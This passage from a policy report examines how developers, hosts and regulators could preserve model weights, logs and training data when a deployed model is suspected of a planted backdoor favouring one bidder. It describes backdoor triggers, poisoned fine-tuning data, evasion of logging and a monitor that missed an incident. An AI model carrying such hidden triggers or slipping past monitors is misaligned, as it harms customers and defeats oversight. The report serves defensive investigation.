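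The analysis includes an example very similar to the procurement case. In the 1980s, an audit of American Airlines' booking software found that it put the airline's own flights at the top of the results, even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president defended the practice to Congress as the reason for building the system, so no forensic work was needed to establish intent. Someone who had planted a secret loyalty would be unlikely to disclose their intent.

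The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced models to give the Department of Energy, on request, materials for testing, possibly including code, training data and weights. Officials could demand the weights a developer still has, but the bill wouldn't stop the developer from overwriting earlier versions. Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse when the current session ends in January.

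| Provision | Status | Weights | Logs | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | From December 2027 at the earliest | No | No | Ten years |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | From December 2027 at the earliest | No | At least six months | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 75a | In force | Probably, if the AI Office orders it | If the AI Office orders it | If the AI Office orders it |
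| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | No | Customers' access to large clusters | Safety plans, audits and test records |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Replaced | No | No | Safety plans and test records |
| California SB 53 | In force | No | No | Unredacted versions of published documents |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | No | No rule on incident evidence | Annual audit |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | No | No | Auditors' own records |
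| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Not passed | Handed over on request, but no duty to keep old versions | No | Handed over on request |

Companies have some reason to keep fewer records than they could. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. A detailed log can too, and a company that never made one has no log to hand over.

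### When privacy law requires deletion

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose, a principle called storage limitation. A possible future investigation is a weak purpose for keeping everyone's conversations. People can also ask a company to erase their data, and the company normally has a month to respond.

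The AI Act does not override data-protection limits on logs. The amended Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR unaffected, and the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

But the GDPR lets a company refuse to erase data that it needs to comply with a legal obligation under EU or member state law. A Californian statute or an American judge's order would not qualify. The company can also refuse if it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim. If neither ground applies, it can rely on its legitimate interests, but it must weigh them against those of the people concerned, who can object.

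Suppose the procurement developer has European customers. On Monday evening it has only an odd audit result, so it would have to justify pausing deletion by its legitimate interest in finding out what went wrong. That argument seems fairly strong for a few weeks of one product's logs. On Tuesday, with 300 unreviewed examples and a possible claim against the engineer, it could also rely on the exception for legal claims. If a losing bidder's sales manager asked for erasure on Wednesday, the developer could refuse to erase data about the bids in question, but it would find it much harder to refuse a user of an unrelated product.

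A preservation duty in European law would make it easier for a developer to justify keeping logs, because the developer could cite a legal obligation instead of arguing that it has a legitimate interest in keeping them. The duty would still have to be proportionate, so legislators couldn't require developers to keep everything.

Weights raise fewer privacy problems than conversations, but they still raise some. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data may contain some of that data, and that regulators could in some cases order a company to erase a model trained unlawfully. One authority might therefore tell a developer to delete the suspect model while another wanted to examine it. Storing the copy securely and banning its use for anything but that examination would meet most of both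 authorities' needs.

### Zero data retention

Some business customers insist on zero data retention, meaning their AI provider stores none of their conversations. Law firms and hospitals have obvious reasons to want this, and it also protects them if somebody breaks into the provider's systems.

The name is a slight overstatement, because providers generally reserve the right to keep material when the law requires it or when they suspect serious misuse. Features that depend on storage, such as uploaded files and saved conversations, usually fall outside the arrangement or don't work under it. The customer can also keep its own copies.

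Those copies may be the only records available to an investigator. If the purchasing departments had zero data retention, the developer could still test Monday's weights with invented bids, but it couldn't look up what the model had told real customers. It would have to ask each department for its records, and some would have none. An attacker could also avoid leaving a record with the provider by sending the trigger phrase only from an account with zero data retention. It is therefore understandable that the Justice Department has suggested prosecutors may question a company's choice of zero data retention, though the choice is usually innocent.

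A provider could keep some evidence without keeping the text by storing the time, the account and the hashes used in model version attestation. It would need to mix a secret random value into each conversation's hash, because otherwise somebody could guess a short prompt, hash the guess and see whether it matched. Nobody could use these records to recover the text of conversations that the customer had deleted. If the provider has agreed by contract to store nothing, the contract might also need changing to allow these records.

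### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles to train models, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence that it reproduced their work, but OpenAI normally erased conversations within 30 days after users deleted them. The publishers argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their conversations.

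On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and store separately, until further notice, all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. It covered the free and paid consumer versions of ChatGPT, ChatGPT Team, and business customers' use of the API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero data retention.

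OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad, forced it to break its promises to users, and conflicted with privacy laws including the GDPR. Some users also tried to join the case to object, and one called the order a mass surveillance programme. The judge rejected that description because a private company was holding the data for a limited purpose in a lawsuit. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI said that it kept the logs in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

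The two sides later agreed that OpenAI's duty to save new logs would end on 26 September 2025, and the court approved this in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue saving logs from accounts the publishers had identified.

The parties then disputed which logs OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million, but OpenAI later wanted to search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them were irrelevant to the case. Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026.

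The broad order had a real basis, because nobody can examine deleted evidence, but it also shows the danger of indiscriminate retention. Months earlier, Wang had asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the conversations of people who had asked for deletion, and she wrote that OpenAI had not answered. Without a practical way to keep less, the court ordered OpenAI to keep everything, and for four and a half months a very large number of people could not rely on their deleted conversations being erased. A developer that had already worked out how to freeze one product's logs would be much better placed to propose a narrower order.

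The archive's size is also a poor measure of its value. The 20 million conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024, so OpenAI had already kept them before the order existed. An order with the same exclusions could have missed the procurement case completely, because it would have preserved a student's deleted homework questions but not the bids of a purchasing department with zero data retention.

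### Keeping less, and what an investigator loses

Because storage is cheap, the main reason to keep fewer logs is privacy. Developers can reduce what they keep in several ways, but each makes a rare trigger harder to find.

A time window limits how far back the logs go. The developer might keep the procurement product's conversations from the 30 days before the audit and delete anything older. This protects many people's privacy, but it loses the date on which the favouritism began. It may also lose the best clue to the culprit, because somebody who plants a secret trigger will probably test it soon after the model goes live, and those conversations are the first to be deleted. If the developer kept the times, accounts and model versions for longer than the text, it could at least see which accounts used the model in its first week.

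Keeping a random sample of conversations works well for estimating how often something happens, which is roughly what the publishers wanted to know about ChatGPT, but it works badly for finding rare events. Suppose the procurement product handles 30 million requests a month and the developer keeps 1% of them. If one request in 100,000 sets off the hidden behaviour, there are about 300 cases, and the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the culprit typed a trigger phrase only ten times in the month, the chance is just under 10%. Even a 10% sample would miss all ten about a third of the time.

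The developer is more likely to preserve the evidence if it keeps every request that mentions the favoured company and samples the rest. But that assumes it has identified the only beneficiary. If the engineer had also planted a preference for another company, sampling would discard most of the evidence of that second preference.

Pseudonymisation replaces names and account numbers with codes and stores the list linking them separately. The GDPR generally still treats the result as personal data, with good reason. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million search queries with a number in place of each user's name, and New York Times reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her queries. Chatbot conversations tend to be much more revealing than searches.

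Replacing names can also remove the trigger from the logs. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the model answered in German when the prompt mentioned Michael. If a program changed "Michael" to "Person 1" throughout the logs, an investigator would see the German answers but not what triggered them. In the procurement logs, the name that matters is a company's, which a thorough program might also replace. The developer should therefore always replace a given name with the same code and keep a list of the names and their codes, so that an investigator with permission can reverse the change.

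Sealed storage keeps the complete logs but encrypts them, with the key divided among several people, as with the weights. It loses no evidence, so it is the best of these methods for finding a rare trigger. But it protects privacy the least, because the conversations still exist and a court could order someone to decrypt them. An investigator may also be unable to get access, since the key holders will want a good reason to unlock the logs and the evidence needed to justify that may be in the logs themselves.

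One way round this is to let a program search the sealed logs and release only what it finds. Anthropic's search suggests this could work at scale, because its first scan ruled out about 98% of the 481 million transcripts before any closer reading. But the method only works if the program can detect the relevant records. When Anthropic tested new automated monitors on the old incidents, they missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the real internet as a simulation.

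## Preservation rules in aviation, defence contracting and critical infrastructure

Three US rules require a company to preserve evidence as soon as a certain kind of incident happens, even if nobody has sued and no official has asked for it. They apply to aircraft operators, defence contractors and, once the third rule takes effect, companies that run critical infrastructure. None of them mentions AI models, but all three deal with the procurement developer's problem of having to make something safe quickly without losing the evidence.

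### Aircraft wreckage

*Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records* (49 CFR 830.10, in the eCFR) requires the operator of a crashed aircraft, usually an airline, to preserve the wreckage, the cargo and mail, the flight and voice recordings, and all records about the crew and the aircraft's operation and maintenance. The duty lasts until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes custody of the material or releases it, so an operator that hears nothing from the NTSB must keep preserving it.

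The duty also applies to listed incidents in which nobody was hurt, such as an in-flight fire or a flight-control failure. Operators can easily tell when the duty begins because they don't have to decide whether anyone is to blame or likely to sue.

The operator must also keep its reports, internal documents and memoranda about the accident. These can matter as much as the wreckage. For example, company documents made up most of the AI-related evidence in the NTSB's file on the Uber crash.

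Before the NTSB takes custody of aircraft wreckage, people may move or disturb it only as far as necessary to reach injured or trapped people, protect the wreckage from further damage, or protect the public from injury. If they have to move it, they must, where possible, sketch, photograph and take notes on its original position and condition.

This exception allows urgent work only as far as safety requires. A fire crew can cut open the fuselage to reach a passenger, but the airline can't use the rescue to justify scrapping the engines. The photographs preserve some of the evidence that the rescue destroys, so an investigator who later finds a bent panel may be able to tell whether the crash or the fire crew bent it.

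For the procurement model, the equivalent of the rescue would be to stop sending it customers' bids. A similar exception would not cover overwriting the weights, because the developer can protect its customers without doing so.

The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand's rule also lets people disconnect the cockpit voice recorder and the flight data recorder. A recorder that still has power can record over its oldest material, so disconnecting it serves the same purpose as suspending the scheduled deletion of logs.

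A separate statute, 49 U.S.C. 1155, sets the penalties. Congress originally limited the civil fine to $1,000, a small sum for an airline. But anyone who knowingly and without authority removes, conceals or withholds part of an aircraft involved in an accident can go to prison for up to ten years.

### Copies of hacked defence systems

Many US defence contracts include a standard clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, that requires contractors to report a covered cyber incident to the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) within 72 hours of discovering it. According to Aprio's *What Are the Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements for Department of Defense Contractors*, the contractor must also "preserve and protect images of all known affected information systems", along with relevant monitoring data, for at least 90 days after the report.

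An image is a complete copy of a computer's storage. Once the contractor has made one, it can clean the original machine and return it to use, so the clause needs a rescue exception much less than the aviation rule does. The procurement developer would do essentially the same thing by copying Monday's model before repairing it.

The department has 90 days to request the material or decline it. If it does neither, the contractor may then delete the images, whereas an airline in the same position would have to keep the wreckage. The defence clause is therefore cheaper to comply with, but evidence may be lost if officials do not recognise within three months that they need it.

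The duty also depends on whether the contract includes the DFARS clause. The department widened the clause in August 2015 to protect more kinds of information and cover more incidents (Federal Register, 2015). But ND-ISAC's *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* notes an exception for contracts that are solely for off-the-shelf products. If the department bought the same access to the procurement model as every other customer, the contract might not include the clause. Under *DoD damage assessment activities*, the department's procedures for its own staff, officials must check for the clause before they start assessing the damage. If the clause is missing, the assessment may count as a change to the contract.

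Suppose the contract did include the clause. If somebody had swapped the weights at one of the two hosts, an image of the affected machines there should contain the swapped weights. If the engineer had instead poisoned the fine-tuning data, an image of the machines that serve customers would contain the finished model, but probably not the 300 examples or the earlier checkpoints. The contractor only has to copy systems it knows are affected, and it may not yet know that the training system is one of them.

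### The critical infrastructure rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, includes an explicit duty to preserve data. But under the U.S. Code, this duty takes effect only on a date set in a final rule from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing it. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

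The final rule may differ from the proposal. Many commenters wanted a narrower rule, and *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) says that CISA's public meetings in June may indicate how the agency will settle the main disputes.

Under the proposal, a company would have to preserve ten categories of material, if it has them:

- communications with the attacker
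- signs of compromise, including samples of malicious software
- relevant log entries
- memory captures, disk images and affected machines
- network traffic data
- information about how the attacker got in
- version numbers, configuration settings and similar system information
- details of any stolen data
- records of any ransom payment
- reports about the incident

Model weights are not on the list, but the weights of a deployed model would probably count as a forensic artefact, because the examples in that category, such as disk images, are not exhaustive. A backdoored model might also count as malicious software.

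Training data are less certain to be preserved. CISA explains that companies would need to keep only the logs, memory captures and images that they believe in good faith are relevant. A developer might apply the same test to its training data and discard the clean examples in good faith, even though the poisoning may depend on them.

The company would have to keep everything in its original format, which should stop a developer from saving only a compressed version of the weights. But, as under spoliation law, it would not have to create new records.

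#### When the duty would begin and end

The duty to preserve evidence would begin when the company reasonably believes that a covered incident has happened, or when it pays a ransom if that comes first. The company would have 72 hours from forming that belief to report the incident, so it would have to start preserving evidence before the reporting deadline. A company that concluded on Tuesday that an intruder had swapped its weights couldn't overwrite them on Wednesday and report the incident on Friday, a sequence that the EU and state reporting rules do not rule out.

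The duty would last until at least two years after the company's latest required report, so a supplementary report six months after the first would extend the total to about two and a half years. CISA looked at comparable rules and chose two years, the low end of the range, to limit costs. Port facilities keep security records for two years, chemical and nuclear facilities keep incident records for three, and federal agencies keep most logs for 30 months.

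CISA also says that companies often don't learn the full extent or cause of a sophisticated attack until months after discovering it. One of its examples is SUNBURST, malware that attackers hid in legitimate updates to SolarWinds software. This delay is a good reason to keep evidence for two years rather than 90 days when a model is compromised, since the model can also reach customers as an apparently normal update. At the storage price used earlier, keeping the procurement model's weights for two years would cost $960. Keeping all 64 full checkpoints would cost about $430,000, so a long retention period makes it more important to decide which checkpoints to keep.

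#### What would count, and what happens to a company that deletes the evidence

The proposed rule would probably cover the procurement developer, because information technology is a critical infrastructure sector and the developer is probably large enough. But a covered incident has to be substantial, such as one that causes a substantial loss of a system's integrity. Swapped weights could meet that test, but Monday's audit finding wouldn't, because the developer doesn't yet have grounds to believe that anyone interfered with the model.

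CIRCIA is much weaker on enforcement. The U.S. Code lets CISA request information from a company it believes has failed to report an incident. If the company doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA can issue a subpoena, and a court can punish disobedience as contempt. These powers address a failure to report, and a subpoena can't recover weights the company has already overwritten. The proposal would also require CISA to refer some non-compliance, which could probably include a failure to preserve evidence, to an official who can exclude companies from government contracts.

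Under the proposal, nobody could use a company's report to CISA as evidence in court, which would reduce the legal risk of writing a candid report. The protection would not cover the preserved logs, so a bidder who sued could still ask for them.

### The three rules side by side

| | Aviation | Defence contracts | Critical infrastructure (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accident or a listed incident | Discovery of a cyber incident | Reasonable belief that a substantial incident happened, or a ransom payment |
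| Object | Wreckage, cargo, mail, recordings and related records | Images of systems known to be affected, and relevant monitoring data | Ten categories of existing data and records |
| Duration | Until the NTSB takes custody or releases the material | At least 90 days after the report | At least two years after the latest required report |
| Custodian | The operator, then the NTSB if it takes over | The contractor, unless the department requests the material | The affected company, even if somebody else stores the data |
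| Exception | Rescue, protecting the wreckage and protecting the public | No rescue exception, but the department can decline the material | No rescue exception, but no duty to create records |
| Penalty | A civil fine, or prison for knowingly removing or hiding parts | Ordinary contract remedies, with no fine in the clause | No specific fine for failing to preserve, but possible exclusion from government contracts |

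All three rules initially leave the evidence with the organisation that had the accident or breach. This is practical because the organisation already has the material and can act within minutes, but it is riskier when an insider is a suspect. Only the aviation rule provides for an independent investigator to routinely take over custody of the evidence.

### Do such rules improve investigations?

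There is little direct evidence that preservation rules improve investigations. CISA's middle estimate is that its whole proposal, including the reporting duties, would cost about $245 million a year, but it describes the benefits without quantifying them. It argues that a failure to preserve evidence can make attackers much harder to identify and prosecute. This is very plausible, but CISA doesn't estimate how many investigations have failed for that reason or how many its rule would save. It cites a finding that companies are nearly five times as likely to fix a vulnerability quickly when CISA has issued an alert about it. That supports sharing warnings, but it doesn't show that preserved evidence leads to better investigations.

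Aviation's safety record is not much help in judging the effect of the preservation duty either. The duty applies to every accident that operators must report, so there is no obvious group of similar accidents without it to compare. Better aircraft, training and air traffic control have also made flying safer.

Individual cases can show what preserved evidence contributes. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and the crew landed safely. The recovered plug and the aircraft helped the NTSB establish that four bolts had been missing. But the cockpit voice recorder kept running after the landing and recorded over the flight, so investigators lost the crew's conversation even though a preservation rule was in force.

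Investigators also wanted to know who had worked on the plug at Boeing's factory four months earlier. Boeing couldn't find a record of the work, and its security cameras had recorded over the footage long before the accident. A preservation duty triggered by the accident in January would have started too late to save it. Investigators could tell from the physical evidence what was wrong with the aircraft, but they needed routine records to find the people responsible, much as they would with a compromised model.

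### How far a model resembles a wreck

The aviation rule has to restrict what people do to wreckage because each wreck is unique, moving it changes the evidence, and some tests destroy the part being examined. A model is much easier to preserve because a developer can copy it exactly, confirm with a hash that the copy is identical, and let several investigators test duplicates at once. Once a copy is stored safely, the developer can retrain or delete the original without harming the investigation. Losing the suspect model's weights would therefore be harder to excuse than losing a wreck's original position, which a rescue may make unavoidable.

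Some evidence about a model, such as an agent's working memory, is as easily lost as the position of wreckage. Photographing the screen before stopping the agent serves the same purpose as the sketches and photographs in the aviation rule.

Deciding when the duty to preserve evidence begins is a bigger problem for the analogy. A crash is usually obvious and takes the aircraft out of service. A compromised model may keep working well for almost everyone, so the developer may not notice and has a commercial reason to keep the service running. The Alaska Airlines flight is a closer parallel than a crash, because the aircraft survived and its recorder kept erasing evidence. A rule for models that applied only after visible damage, as many of the AI reporting laws do, would often begin too late.

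Custody is also harder with a model than with a wrecked aircraft, which can no longer fly and is too large to steal without a lorry. A copied model works as well as the original and fits on one drive, so the sealed copy needs encryption and a divided key.

Taking custody of one copy of a model also leaves the others in place, whereas nobody else has a wreck once the NTSB takes it. If a regulator took the developer's copy of the procurement model, both hosts could still be running theirs, and they might have no duty of their own to preserve or disable those copies.

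Ending the duty would also be riskier for models than for wreckage. When investigators release wreckage, the owner gets back damaged metal whose value is mostly as scrap or spare parts. A released model would be as capable and as dangerous as it was when it was sealed. A preservation rule for models would therefore need to specify who decides when the investigation is over, and whether the custodian must then destroy the copy.

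## What hosts and cloud providers would have to keep

Hosts' copies of a suspect model can be strong evidence, particularly against a dishonest developer, but existing law rarely requires hosts to keep anything until an official asks.

### Four kinds of host

A cloud provider that rents out machines has good records about its customers but often knows very little about their models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the provider supplies computers, storage and networks, and the developer builds its own service on them. To bill customers, the provider has to record who used which machines and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that providers could probably use such records to tell training a large model from running one, and that investigators could use them after an incident. The records might reveal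 a training run missing from the developer's own logs. The provider also controls the administrative system that can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a customer's machines. It normally deletes a customer's files when the customer tells it to or closes the account.

A platform that sells access to another firm's model runs the model on its own systems, so every prompt and answer passes through them. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others this way through Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS runs each developer's models in a separate account that the developer can't access. An engineer at the developer therefore shouldn't be able to replace or delete Bedrock's copy of a model without help from AWS.

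How much of a conversation Bedrock stores depends on the model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it stores nearly all conversations with Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days. For most OpenAI models, it stores only conversations flagged by an automatic abuse filter, which would be unlikely to flag a ranking of bids. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it stores no conversations with Claude Opus 4.8. AWS doesn't share the stored conversations with the developer. When customers buy access to a model through Bedrock, AWS may therefore have the only central record of the model's answers, and only for a month.

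A public model host such as Hugging Face has the complete files and usually a record of who uploaded each version. It also controls whether the public can download the files. But the uploader can normally delete the repository too, which is a problem if the uploader is the culprit.

A customer running its own copy has the model file, its own prompts and the model's answers, but no information about the training. Nobody else can easily delete that copy, but the customer may well delete it when the next version arrives, because it has no reason to store two terabytes it no longer uses. The copy may also have been compressed by rounding its weights, so it may behave slightly differently from the original.

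### Why a second copy is worth having

Suppose the procurement developer overwrites Monday's weights and later insists that the model treated every bidder fairly. An investigator with a host's copy can test that claim by swapping the company names and checking whether the model's decisions change. The copy can also help an honest developer, because a losing bidder would otherwise have little reason to trust the developer's tests of its own file.

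Relying on hosts makes the most sense when the developer is the suspect. The Council of Europe's explanatory report on the Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime, says that an order to preserve data works well when the custodian is trustworthy, "such as a reputable business". It recommends search and seizure when the custodian is untrustworthy, because the custodian could disobey an order. If a host has a copy of the developer's file, the police can order the host to preserve it without first raiding the developer or relying on its honesty.

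Hosts are not always independent of developers, though. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that many leading developers either run large clouds themselves or have close partnerships with cloud companies, as OpenAI does with Microsoft. A host can also be the place where the tampering happened. Hugging Face suffered an intrusion in July 2026, and in the procurement case somebody may have swapped the weights at one of the hosts. If the two hosts' files differ, the difference is a lead, but it doesn't show which file is genuine.

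Some hosts already offer a form of model version attestation. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models for others, describes a system that lets customers check on each request that its servers are using the weights it has committed to. But this doesn't oblige the host to keep those weights, so an investigator might be able to prove which weights were in use without having a copy to test.

A host will usually have the training data and earlier checkpoints only if the developer trained the model there.

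### Encrypted weights and deletion clauses

A host may have a copy that it can't read. Developers worry about theft, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how to run a model on somebody else's machines without revealing it to them:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and uploads them.
2. The host's hardware sets up an enclave and signs a statement of which code it is running.
3. A key service checks the statement and releases the key only to approved code.
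4. The weights exist in readable form only inside the enclave.

The host can still copy the encrypted file and record its hash. But the copy cannot be decrypted if the developer destroys the key, so requiring the host to keep the file achieves little unless someone else is required to keep the key. The developer may also be able to cause delay without destroying the key. According to AWS's documentation, a customer who imports a model into Bedrock can encrypt it with its own key and later revoke the service's access to that key.

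Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that developers of models with dangerous capabilities may want to keep the weights inside enclaves from the start of training, so that even their own staff can't read them. This is a good defence against insiders stealing the model, but nobody could then make a readable copy for investigators. Investigators would have to run their tests inside an enclave, using code approved beforehand.

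Contracts can be as much of an obstacle as encryption. A cloud contract commonly requires the host to delete a customer's data when the customer asks or leaves. For personal data, Article 28 of the GDPR requires the contract to provide for deletion or return at the end of the service, unless EU or national law requires the host to keep a copy. A host that has heard a rumour about the procurement model would therefore take a legal risk by ignoring the developer's instruction to delete. A guilty executive could exploit this by ending the contract. Even a conscientious host can't solve this alone, but a statutory duty to preserve the data would normally override the instruction.

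### What the law already requires of providers

Providers already have some duties to preserve evidence, mostly in criminal cases:

| | What starts the duty | How long it lasts | Does it reach model weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 2703(f) | A request from a government body | 90 days, plus 90 on a renewed request | Probably, at a host that serves the public |
| 18 U.S.C. 2258A(h) | The provider's own report of child abuse material | One year | Almost never |
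| Budapest Convention, Article 16 | An order or similar measure in a specific criminal investigation | Up to 90 days, renewable if national law allows | Yes, if the order specifies them |

Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, a provider must, at the government's request, take "all necessary steps to preserve records and other evidence in its possession" while the government seeks a court order or other legal process. USENIX's *§ 2703(f) Requests to Preserve* notes that the government needs no court order to make the request, which covers only existing records. Tadayon's *Preservation Requests and the Fourth Amendment* describes Google, Amazon and many other companies copying users' account information every day in response to such requests. Because no judge reviews the requests, critics ask whether the copying is an unconstitutional seizure.

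Section 2703(f) applies to communications providers and to "remote computing services", which offer computer storage or processing to the public. Public repositories and cloud providers that rent out machines should qualify, and platforms like Bedrock probably qualify too. A customer running its own copy of a model for its own staff does not.

Whether weights count as "other evidence" is less certain, but the government's reading, which includes them, seems better. The words are broad, and a weights file uploaded for storage is data that a customer has sent over a network, like any other file in a cloud account. A host could argue that Congress never meant to include a commercial product, because the rest of the section is about customers' communications and account records. Prosecutors who want more certainty can use the U.S. Code's *Backup preservation* section, which lets them require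 a backup copy of electronic communications within two business days, without telling the customer. They would need a subpoena or court order, and would have to argue that the weights file is a communication.

The child-abuse rule covers much less material but has a more useful trigger, the provider's own report. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18, §2258A*, when a provider reports suspected child abuse material to the CyberTipline, a US reporting service, the report counts as a request to preserve the reported content for a year. No official has to read it first. U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended the period from 90 days. The duty also covers accessible files that give context to the report, so it might just include an image model that somebody had fine-tuned to produce such material, but it would not cover a model that favours one bidder.

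Article 16 of the Budapest Convention most easily covers model weights, because it applies to any type of stored computer data. It covers data that a person possesses or controls, even if the data is stored elsewhere, so a preservation order to the developer could extend to files on a host's machines. The convention requires the roughly 80 countries that have joined to give their authorities the power to order preservation, but it doesn't bind hosts directly. The UN cybercrime convention has a very similar article.

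Like the other preservation duties, Article 16 covers only data that already exist, so it can't bring back a conversation that a platform deleted after 30 days.

### What happens when a repository removes a model

In May 2026, somebody published on Hugging Face a fake copy of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that removes personal details from text. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes the attack. The attacker had copied OpenAI's description and added an instruction to run a small program. On Windows, this program fetched a command from a public web page and eventually installed software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though HiddenLayer thinks that number was almost certainly inflated.

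Hugging Face took the repository down after HiddenLayer reported it. The Hacker News (2026) writes that the company "disabled" access, while HiddenLayer uses both "disabled" and "removed". The difference would matter to an investigator because a host can block downloads and keep the files on its servers, or it can erase them, and the public page looks much the same afterwards. Neither account reports whether Hugging Face kept a copy of the files or the upload records.

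HiddenLayer did keep some evidence. It published hashes of the malicious programs and the web addresses they used. It also used its own records of Hugging Face to find six more repositories, from another account, that contained a nearly identical program. The hashes help others recognise copies of the programs, but they can't replace the files.

Some evidence was available only to Hugging Face. Of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the fake model, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. Sign-up times and network addresses might show whether one person controlled them, but a takedown that erased the accounts could erase those records too. The command was on an outside web page, where the attacker could change it at any time, so even a perfect copy of the repository would not show what a victim's computer had received on a given day.

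Removing a model from public view may not destroy it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face with their safety training removed, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. Three accounts had published 52% of the copies. If Hugging Face removes an original, the copies remain on other accounts and services.

Those copies are a poor substitute for the original as evidence. Compression has changed the weights, and whoever made a copy has no record of who uploaded the original, or from where. The copies can also vanish without warning. One of the three accounts, which held 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. A takedown can therefore leave a dangerous model in circulation while destroying the best evidence of who made it. A repository could preserve that evidence by blocking downloads, sealing the complete files and keeping the account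 records for a fixed period.

### The procurement developer's two hosts

Suppose one of the two hosts rents machines to the procurement developer and the other sells access to the model on its own platform. On Monday evening, none of the three provider duties requires either host to keep anything, because no official has made a request and the model has not produced child abuse material.

#### Who tells the hosts

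The developer is best placed to notify the hosts, because it knows about the audit and its deployment logs list where the model runs. Its notice could simply give the suspect file's hash and an instruction to keep that file and the related logs. It need not mention the engineer or the favoured company. The developer should separately tell the hosts to stop serving the model, because people may continue to use data while it is being preserved, as the Council of Europe notes.

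A guilty executive would not send the notice, so the auditors or the police would have to. If somebody reported the engineer to the FBI on Tuesday, an agent who knew about both hosts could send them preservation requests under section 2703(f) that day. Article 17 of the Budapest Convention deals with a similar problem for traffic data, the records of where a communication came from and where it went. One solution in the explanatory report is for each provider to pass the order to the next one in the chain. That would not work well here, since each host deals with the developer and may not know about the other.

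Delay would do more damage at the platform than at the rental company. Suppose the model went on sale on the platform 28 days before the audit, and the platform keeps conversations for 30 days. On Wednesday, the platform will start deleting conversations from the first day, which are the most likely to show the culprit testing a trigger. If the customers have chosen zero data retention, the platform will have none of their conversations to preserve.

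#### Who pays

At the price used earlier, storing two copies of the weights would cost only $480 for the six months that a renewed government request can last. Section 2703(f) has no provision for payment. Section 2706 requires the government to reimburse a provider's reasonable costs when it obtains data, but this may not cover the cost of keeping data that it never obtains.

It would be fairest for the developer to pay, since it sells the model and already pays for most of the storage. But the host's duty shouldn't depend on payment, because cloud providers eventually delete the files of customers who stop paying, so a developer could destroy the evidence by letting its account lapse. The host could keep the evidence and recover the cost later.

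#### Copies in different countries

Suppose the rental company's machines are in Virginia and the platform's are in Frankfurt. The conversations may be in Frankfurt too, since AWS, for example, stores them in the region that processed the request. If the platform is an American company, a provision Congress added in 2018 extends its duties under section 2703 to data it controls abroad. If it is a German company with no American business, US investigators would have to ask Germany for help. Article 29 of the Budapest Convention covers such requests and requires preservation for at least 60 days, to give the investigators time to formally request the data.

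Since August 2026, an EU regulation has given European prosecutors a quicker route by letting them send a preservation order directly to a provider in another member state. The order lasts 60 days and can be extended by 30. Like Article 16, it is for criminal cases, so a regulator that only wanted to know why the model favoured one company could not use either.

Keeping a copy where it already is causes far fewer legal conflicts than sending it abroad. Under US law, a provider that argues that disclosing a foreign customer's communications would break the law of certain partner countries must preserve the data while a court decides, but normally doesn't have to hand it over during that time. The same approach would suit weights, because the Frankfurt host could seal its copy on Monday and the question of who may examine it could be settled later.

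A copy in China would be harder to reach. China has not joined the Budapest Convention, and its data security law bars companies from giving data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. Investigators elsewhere would probably have to work from the copies in Virginia and Frankfurt, if those hosts had heard about the problem before Friday.

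## Whether regulators should require preservation, and how a rule could work

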